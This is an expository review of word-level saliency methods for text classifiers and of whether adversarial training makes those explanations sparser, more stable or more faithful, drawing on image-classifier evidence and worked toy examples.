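# Word-level explanations of adversarially trained text classifiers: stability and faithfulness

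## Word saliency, adversarial training and what "better explanations" means

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a class and a confidence but no reason. A common way to explain a prediction is an attribution map, which gives each word a score for how much it contributed. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps, heat maps or highlight explanations. Software usually displays them as coloured highlighting over the sentence.

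Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs deliberately altered to make it err, usually to make its predictions more robust. In image classifiers it also makes saliency maps look cleaner, and since about 2021 researchers have asked whether text classifiers benefit in the same way. Whether an adversarially trained model has better explanations than its standard version depends on how one computes the saliency maps and what one means by "better".

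### What people use attribution maps for

Word-level explanations are mainly used to check what a classifier relies on. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Word scores showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers then removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy dropped to 88.6% on the newsgroup test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw word-level explanations of both classifiers generally picked the retrained one as better, despite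 its lower test accuracy.

Other cases follow the same pattern. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a demonstration in *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) traced a sentiment model's mistaken "positive" to the phrase "tony hawk style". Researchers also still compare classifiers by their word scores. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two detectors of biased language in news this way. In one, the words in false alarms had higher scores than the words in correct detections. The other showed the reverse pattern and produced 63% fewer false alarms.

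All of these diagnoses assume that the map reflects what the classifier used. If it does not, or if it changes whenever someone swaps a word for a synonym, a developer may overlook a real fault and spend time repairing an imagined one.

### From words to class scores

A network computes with numbers, so it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. In the notation of *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), an embedding function $E$ turns a text $s$ of $p$ tokens into a matrix $X = E(s)$, with $p$ columns of $d$ numbers each. A function $f$ then turns $X$ into one score per class, so the classifier is $F(s) = f(E(s))$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A last step can convert these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The dimension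 $d$ was 60 in the small sentiment networks studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015). It is 768 in the base version of BERT, the pretrained language model used in most experiments on this question.

Words are discrete, but their embeddings are continuous vectors. The vector for "great" can change by an arbitrarily small amount, so a class score can be differentiated with respect to it. Gradient-based attribution and one of the two main kinds of adversarial training for text depend on this.

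### Scoring the words

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $f_c$ for the score of class $c$. **Gradient saliency** is the size of the gradient:

$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(X) \rVert$$

Li and colleagues motivated gradient saliency by a first-order approximation. The class score behaves like a linear function of the embedding close to the given input, and the derivative gives the slope in each dimension. This produces $d$ numbers per token, which the user must reduce to one. Ivankay and colleagues add up the absolute values (the L1 norm), while Wallace and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). Others take the plain mean, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares with L2. Positive and negative entries can cancel in the mean, so a word with a large gradient can end up near zero. One can also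 differentiate the probability instead of the logit. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) count six variants of the method based on these options in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*.

**Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself and keeps the sign:

$$G_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f_c(X)$$

A two-word text shows how gradient saliency and gradient times input differ. Suppose the "positive" score is $w \cdot (e_1 + e_2)$ with $w = (1, -1)$, and the embeddings are $(2, 0)$ for "great" and $(0.5, 0.4)$ for "film". The score is $2.5 - 0.4 = 2.1$. Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The derivative with respect to either embedding is $w$, so both words get the same value, which is 1.41 under L2 and zero under the mean. Gradient times input measures, in this model, how much of the score each word's vector supplies.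 It gives 2 to "great" and $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ to "film", and the two add up to the score.

That neat sum is a property of linear models, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Trained networks are nonlinear, and their output can level off. Suppose the toy classifier's output equals the score up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. "Great film" scores 2.1, where the output is flat and the gradient is zero, so both methods give zero to both words even though those words produced the whole output.

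**Integrated gradients** (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues devised for this problem, adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input $B$, the baseline, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(B + \alpha (X - B)\big)\, d\alpha$$

With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, the capped classifier reaches its ceiling after 1/2.1, or 48%, of the path. The gradient is $w$ before that point and zero after it, so "great" gets $2 \times 0.476 = 0.95$ and "film" gets 0.05. They sum to 1, the output. This holds in general. By the chain rule, the word terms at each point of the path add up to the rate at which the output is changing, and integrating a rate of change gives the difference between the endpoints:

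$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f_c(X) - f_c(B)$$

This property is called completeness, and it also provides a check on the arithmetic. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, and they advise adding more if the scores miss the expected total. They justify the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, although the zero vector corresponds to no actual text. The average embedding or the vector of a mask symbol can also serve as the baseline, and each can give a different map. Because of completeness, a model that is more confident relative to its baseline has a larger total IG score, so raw scores from two models are not on a common scale.

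**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients. It deletes random subsets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened text, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results. With $z$ a string of ones and zeros recording which words remain, and $s_z$ the text that $z$ leaves, it solves

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f_c(s_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(s, s_z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

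Here $f_c(s_z)$ is the classifier's output for class $c$ on the shortened text. The weight $\pi$ is larger for texts closer to the original, $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text), $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $\Omega$ limits how many words may have a non-zero coefficient. The coefficients are the attribution scores. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same sentence can return different maps, and a stability test has to account for this. The scores also need not add up to the model's output, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI*. SHAP, which Ghosh used, is a related method that averages a word's effect over the possible subsets of the other words, and its scores do add up to the output.

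| Method | "great" / "film", linear score | "great" / "film", capped score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2) | 1.41 / 1.41 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 / 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| LIME, all four versions of the text weighted equally | 2 / 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.05 |

**Attention weights** come from inside the network. In a transformer, the architecture of BERT, each layer builds a new vector for every position as a weighted average over the tokens. If $q_i$ is the relevance score that the layer computes for token $i$, the weight is

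$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j)}$$

Attention weights are positive, sum to one and require no extra computation, which makes them appealing as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early that a token can also influence the output by routes the weights leave out. Later experiments, which Sarpong and Commey review, found that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Defenders replied that attention may still be one reasonable explanation among several, to be tested case by case. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights, so the user has to decide how to combine them.

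BERT-type models split rarer words into pieces, so these scores must still be merged into one score per word. *More Than Words* (2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". That paper averages the scores of the pieces, Ghosh sums them, which preserves the total, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest. If the three pieces scored 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the word would get 0.07, 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the rule. The paper on the *Inseq* (2023) toolkit calls this kind of merging fundamental but often overlooked. Merging matters particularly for stability, because replacing a one-piece word with a three-piece synonym can change the word's score through the merging rule alone.

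These choices can change which words appear important. For one film-review sentence and one BERT model, Bastings and colleagues show that the token "eastwood" gets the highest score under gradient saliency, the lowest under both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one under integrated gradients. A difference between the maps of two classifiers is therefore informative only if both maps use the same method, baseline, norm and merging rule.

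### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted alteration of each text. The usual statement goes back to work on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues in 2017:

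$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)} \; \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} L\big(F_\theta(\tilde{s}),\, y\big)$$

Here $s$ is a training text, $y$ is its correct label and $N(s)$ is the set of permitted alterations. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. For text, $N(s)$ usually takes one of two forms. Embedding-space adversarial training permits any small shift of the word vectors, even if the shifted vectors don't correspond to real words. Word-substitution adversarial training permits real sentences in which near-synonyms replace some of the words. In both cases, the inner problem can't be solved exactly at realistic sizes, so practical algorithms approximate it.

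The formula contains labels and losses but no attribution map, so any effect on explanations is a by-product. There is some reason to expect one for gradient-based maps. If an attacker can move each embedding in the uncapped toy classifier by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging move is directly against $w$, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$ per word. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the score of "great film" drops from 2.1 to about 0.69. To keep the worst-case score high, training has to keep $\lVert w \rVert$, the quantity that gradient saliency measures, small relative to the score.

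However, this argument does not extend to stability, which depends on how the gradient changes between neighbouring inputs. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, however large it is. In a deep network, even a small gradient can change direction after a synonym swap.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how little an attribution map changes when the input changes slightly. Ivankay and colleagues call it attribution robustness and define it by the worst case:

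$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}} \, d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

$A$ is the attribution map, and $\tilde{s}$ ranges over texts that are close in meaning to $s$ and have the same predicted class. The distance $d$ is $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps, so $d$ is 0 for maps in perfect agreement and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores overall scale, so merely shrinking a model's gradients by a constant factor does not lower $d$.

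Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions of the other two terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether a saliency map matched the model's computation would not need the map.

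An explanation can be stable or faithful without being both. For example, a saliency map that gives 1 to the first word of every text and 0 to the rest doesn't change when words are swapped for synonyms, but it carries no information about the classifier. Some real methods come close to this. Sarpong and Commey cite the finding that randomizing a network's weights leaves the maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for image models, largely unchanged.

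A saliency map can be faithful without being stable or convincing to a reader. Suppose a newsgroup classifier's atheism score is the larger of two numbers, one from the word "Posting" and one from "Host". If these are 1.00 and 0.99 for some post, the whole score comes from "Posting", and a faithful map gives that word all the credit. If a trivial edit then raises the "Host" number to 1.01, a faithful map must move all the credit to "Host", even though the prediction is the same and the score has barely changed. No reader would accept either word as evidence of atheism.

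Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights change with each random draw and are unrelated to the classifier's computation. Yet they look sensible whenever the prediction is correct, so users who trust sensible-looking highlights make better decisions. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still considers plausibility and usefulness to the reader worth measuring, but holds that neither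 is enough without faithfulness.

Research on stability often justifies its importance by linking it to faithfulness. The link relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that is true, a saliency map that changes while the input and the prediction barely do must be unfaithful. The "Posting" and "Host" classifier violates the assumption, since its reasoning changes while its decision stays the same. An unstable map can thus result from a flaw in the attribution method or accurately reflect an erratic classifier. Adversarial training could make the classifier more stable without making the attribution method more reliable.

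Comparing two models involves a related idea, the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A standard model and its adversarially trained version may agree on most test sentences but have different maps, and both maps may be right. The models can still disagree on inputs outside the test set, and adversarial training is meant to make them behave differently on altered text, so a difference between their maps does not necessarily mean there is an error in the attribution method.

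Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness use substitutes. The most common is the masking test, which removes the highest-scored words and measures the change in the output. Sun describes the validity of such substitutes as still an open problem, partly because a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and call for measuring the degree of faithfulness, which can vary by model, task and input. Judging whether adversarial training helps requires such a measure, which must also allow a fair comparison between models trained with and without it.

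## What adversarial training does to saliency maps in image classifiers

The expectation that adversarial training improves explanations comes from research on image classifiers. An image gradient has a value for every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture beside the original. Researchers first noticed the benefit in these pictures, and later measured and proved parts of it.

### Gradients that trace the object

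Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, after only scaling and clipping the values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people also notice.

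Their explanation is that the two kinds of network rely on different features. In their toy problem, one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are only weakly correlated with it. A standard classifier combines the weak features and is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones at once, which drops accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. If image networks behave similarly, the clean and noisy maps may both be accurate for their own models.

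Other ways of making classifiers robust have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019) found this effect under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it in networks whose output cannot change faster than their input. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) trained classifiers to have gradients that look right to people, and the classifiers became more robust.

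*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that only moderately robust models have gradients that align with human perception, and that excessively robust models trained on small ImageNet images lost both accuracy and this alignment.

Much of this evidence is visual. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory", and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualizations. A recent confirmation, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), is also visual. The paper studies attacks that reconstruct private training images from a classifier, and its plots generally show more recognizable structure in the gradients of more robust models.

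### Measuring the resemblance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. Let $x$ be the image as a list of pixel values and $\Psi$ the score of the predicted class. They define alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x) \rangle|}{\lVert \nabla \Psi(x) \rVert}$$

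For an image of a given overall brightness, $\alpha$ is largest when the gradient is proportional to the image. In a linear two-class model with $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z \rangle$, the gradient is $z$ everywhere, and $\alpha(x) = |\langle x, z \rangle| / \lVert z \rVert$. This is also the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the prediction flips, so robustness and alignment are the same quantity in this model.

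For a two-pixel image $x = (3, 1)$, a classifier with $z = (1, 0)$ gives a score of 3, and an attacker must move the image a distance of 3 to flip the prediction. With $z = (1, -2)$, the score is 1 and the distance is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Both classifiers predict the same class, but the first classifier's gradient is concentrated on the bright pixel, as the image is, while the second's is largest on the dim pixel.

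Real networks follow this rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 classifiers on MNIST digits and a series of classifiers on ImageNet, with different degrees of robustness. They used a penalty on the size of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training, so their evidence concerns robustness in general. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, and on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images within one model, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to nonlinearity, since the equality holds only if the model is close to linear around the image.

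They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. Black regions of a digit image have pixel values of zero, so any importance assigned in the map to the absence of ink adds nothing to the numerator. Alignment also changes with the colour space and pixel normalization.

### Why the maps become sparser

A map is sparse when a few pixels hold most of the total score. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explained why adversarial training should have this effect in one-layer models such as logistic regression. Their attacker may shift each input feature by up to $\varepsilon$, a limit known as an $\ell_\infty$ bound. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$, the loss on the worst permitted input is

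$$g\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y \langle w, x \rangle\big)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a feature costs $\varepsilon$, and what it earns on average is the feature's correlation with the label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 costs more than it earns, so training pushes its weight towards zero. In a one-layer model, a feature's IG score is proportional to $(x_i - b_i)\,w_i$, with $b$ the baseline, so sparse weights produce sparse maps.

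They confirmed the effect in deeper networks using the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when one feature has the entire score. Adversarial training raised the Gini index of IG maps by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. Penalizing large weights directly instead raised the index by only 0.004 and 0.022. The largest increase from adversarial training, 0.17, was for a logistic regression on Spambase, a dataset that describes emails mainly by word frequencies. This experiment is the closest of the three to text, but the direct weight penalty raised the index almost as much there, by 0.15.

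Chalasani and colleagues also proved a result about stability. Let $\mathrm{IG}^L(x, x')$ be the scores that divide the change in loss between $x$ and a nearby $x'$ among the features. For one-layer models with a convex loss,

$$L(x) + \max_{x'} \lVert \mathrm{IG}^L(x, x') \rVert_1 = \max_{x'} L(x')$$

At the worst $x'$, every feature's contribution raises the loss, so by completeness the absolute scores add up to the total rise. The adversarial loss is the original loss plus this rise, so adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on these scores. The penalty is a proxy for the difference between the maps of $x$ and $x'$, and the justification for using it is only intuitive. The main experiments measured sparsity, not stability.

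Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the sparsity argument to networks with one hidden layer. Their proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of many data points, a wide hidden layer and a shrinking $\varepsilon$. In that limit, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes a combination of average gradient size and model complexity. The measure of gradient size depends on the attacker. If the attacker may shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and penalizing this sum tends to push small entries to zero. For an attacker limited by the total Euclidean length of the shift (an $\ell_2$ bound), gradient size is the gradient's Euclidean length, which small entries barely affect.

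Their experiments are consistent with this. Adversarial training raised gradient sparsity, also measured from 0 to 1, from about 0.12 to 0.20 in a small network that told frogs from ships. Larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed the same trend, including at small values of $\varepsilon$ that left accuracy nearly unchanged. Most gradient values were close to zero, but few were exactly zero. Training against a Euclidean attacker did not increase sparsity.

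*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) studies a different kind of explanation, a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction however the other pixels vary within a given range. These sets also tended to be smaller for an adversarially trained digit classifier. This is nearly the same as saying that the classifier is robust, since a robust network tolerates changes to more pixels.

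### Stability: better under noise, worse relative to the output

The most complete recent comparison is by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They trained three versions of each convolutional classifier: standard, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with an added block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each value by up to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 1/255 on ImageNette. They computed raw gradients and IG for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

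Their theoretical starting point is a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x \rangle)$, where the gradient map $\phi$ satisfies

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup |H''| \cdot \lVert w \rVert^2 \cdot \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how quickly the slope changes, which adversarial training does not directly limit.

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. For the first, they added random noise that left the prediction unchanged and computed the structural similarity of the maps before and after. Adversarially trained networks had more stable maps on all three datasets, and blurring helped further. The second measure, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$, and lower values are better:

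$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert (\phi(x) - \phi(x')) / \phi(x) \big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, division by $\phi(x)$ is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable in all six comparisons. The table gives the standard, adversarially trained and blurred versions, in that order.

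| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (Gini), gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Sparsity (Gini), IG | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| ROS (lower is better), gradient | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| ROS (lower is better), IG | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

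Blurring recovered part of the lost output-side stability, but in this comparison the standard networks kept the best ROS throughout.

ROS is awkward for comparing standard and robust models because it divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose a small change to the image alters both models' maps by 10%, but moves the standard model's logits by 0.5 and the robust model's by 0.1. The ratio is 0.2 for the standard model and 1.0 for the robust one, although their maps were equally stable. ROS also puts sparse maps at a disadvantage, because dividing by a pixel score close to zero turns a tiny change into a large relative one. Adversarial training steadies the logits and makes the maps sparser, so ROS could rise even if the maps moved no more than before.

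Adversarial training also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The maps came only from images that every version classified correctly, so the comparison provides little evidence about explanations of the robust models' additional errors.

### Clean maps and faithful maps

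People preferred the robust models' maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, who did not know which model had produced each one. The students rated, on a five-point scale, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for the standard models, 2.99 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for the blurred ones. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. Some participants described the adversarially trained maps as sharper but incomplete. These ratings measure plausibility, and the students trusted the standard models least although these were the most accurate on ordinary images.

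The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Bhusal and colleagues used a test called ROAD, which removes the highest-scored pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates and measures how far the model's performance falls. A larger fall gives a higher score, which indicates a more faithful map. Adversarial training improved the score in three of the six comparisons, left one unchanged and lowered two by 0.01.

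| ROAD score (standard / adversarially trained / blurred) | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

It is also unclear how much such a score proves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that beat leading methods on existing metrics, and reports that several removal tests rank attribution methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds that the results depend on how finely one divides the image, what replaces the removed parts and which class's confidence one records. Its review of earlier work concludes that looking at the maps cannot establish whether they are faithful.

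A noisy map may be the faithful one, because common image networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Methods that smooth the explanation afterwards lose some faithfulness because they in effect explain a simpler surrogate model. Adversarial training avoids this loss because it changes the classifier itself, and the clean map is the exact gradient of the new classifier. That map therefore can't be used to explain the standard model's predictions, and someone who wants the cleaner explanations has to deploy the robust model and accept its accuracy.

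A recognizable gradient also does not mean that the network has learned to see as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and compares their main directions of variation with those of natural images. The overlap rose slightly with robustness, but even for the most robust models it stayed close to what random directions would give.

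### What changes when the input is text

A pixel's gradient has a position in the picture and one value per colour channel, whereas a word's gradient in BERT has 768 values with no natural order. Before these values are reduced to one score, nobody can tell by looking at them whether they resemble the sentence.

One can still compute alignment for "great film" in the toy classifier of the previous section. The numerator is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, 2.1, and the full gradient has length 2, so the alignment is 1.05, which is again the distance to the point where the score reaches zero. But one cannot tell from this number whether the score came from "great" or from "film", and the visual reason for wanting a high value no longer applies.

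Sparsity also depends on whether one counts dimensions or words. A gradient can be zero in 767 of the 768 dimensions for every word and still give all the words the same saliency. Whether training should favour maps with few important words depends on how it limits the attacker. If the attacker may move each word's vector separately by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change in a locally linear score is $\varepsilon \sum_i S_i$, where $S_i$ is the L2 norm of the score's gradient with respect to word $i$'s vector. Penalising this sum favours few salient words. With a single Euclidean limit for the whole sentence, the worst change is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i S_i^2}$, and penalising it does not favour sparsity across words. Lunk and colleagues' theorem allows any norm, but it covers networks with one hidden layer, not transformers.

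The deeper difference is that a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, and people would give it the same label. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the human-looking gradients to training that teaches the network to ignore changes people ignore. The points between word embeddings are not text, so no reader can say whether the label should stay the same there, although some training methods steer the shifts towards real words. Word substitution produces real sentences, but each swap is a jump of fixed size, which the theory for small $\varepsilon$ does not describe. The blurring that helped Bhusal and colleagues has no obvious equivalent in text either, since averaging neighbouring positions would mix "not" with "good". *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives a general warning that outside images, robust features need not match patterns that people perceive, and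 that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

### Four predictions for text

The image finding contains several claims, and a text classifier could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. **Sparser maps.** An adversarially trained text classifier should concentrate its attribution on fewer words than the standard model does, which one can test with the Gini index of the word scores. The image evidence for sparsity is strong, and there is a theory behind it, but both depend on the kind of limit placed on the attacker.

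2. **More stable maps.** Replacing a word with a synonym should change the map less if the predicted class stays the same. On images, stability improved under random noise and worsened relative to the change in output. Random noise is also a milder test than an explanation attack, which searches for the most damaging change.

3. **More faithful maps.** The highest-scored words should account for more of what the classifier used. This prediction has the least support from images, where removal tests gave mixed results and the tests themselves are in dispute.

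4. **Maps closer to what people would highlight.** The scores should overlap more with the words that human annotators mark as reasons for the label. On images, people clearly preferred the robust models' maps. If the cause is that training teaches a model to ignore changes that people ignore, synonym swaps should produce this effect more readily than arbitrary shifts of the embeddings.

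## Choosing how to train: shifted embeddings or swapped words

Testing these predictions means comparing a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one that is in fact robust. If the adversarially trained model still fails on most altered sentences, finding that its maps are no better than the standard model's would be weak evidence about robust models in general. So it is important to choose a suitable training method and to check how robust the trained model is.

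### One step in embedding space

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted adversarial training to text by moving the word vectors. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and was common before transformers. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings of a text, joined into one long vector. If the loss were linear near the text, the most damaging shift of length $\varepsilon$ would point straight along the gradient:

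$$r = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

If $g = (3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the gradient has length 5, so $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the loss rises by about $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. A shift of the same length along the second coordinate alone raises it by only 4.

Random shifts do far worse in realistic dimensions. A 20-word text with 768 numbers per word has 15,360 coordinates, and a random direction in that space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so its effect on the loss is typically about 1% of the maximum. Miyato and colleagues used random noise as a control, and every version of adversarial training outperformed every version of noise.

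Each training step computes $g$, adds $r$ to the embeddings, measures the loss again with the correct label, and updates the weights to lower the sum of the ordinary and the adversarial loss. Training could lengthen all the embeddings until a shift of length $\varepsilon$ no longer mattered. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to zero mean and unit variance.

Their second method, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels. It penalises the difference between the model's predictions on the original and the shifted text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions:

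$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid X)\;\Vert\;p(\cdot \mid X + r)\,\big]$$

The shift $r$ should make this difference as large as possible. At $r = 0$ the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the algorithm first takes a small random step and computes the gradient there. Because the penalty does not use the correct label, it also works on unlabelled text. With 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled film reviews from IMDB, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91%.

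Miyato and colleagues wanted both methods to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and a lot of later work tuned embedding-space training for the same purpose. They did not offer either method as a defence, since an attacker who can only submit text has no access to the embeddings. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) introduced a variant, iAdvT-Text, that restricts the shifts to directions towards real words.

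### Several steps: FreeLB

A deep network's loss is not linear, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for images, takes several shorter steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shortens it to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that. PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ extra passes through the network and then trains only on the last point.

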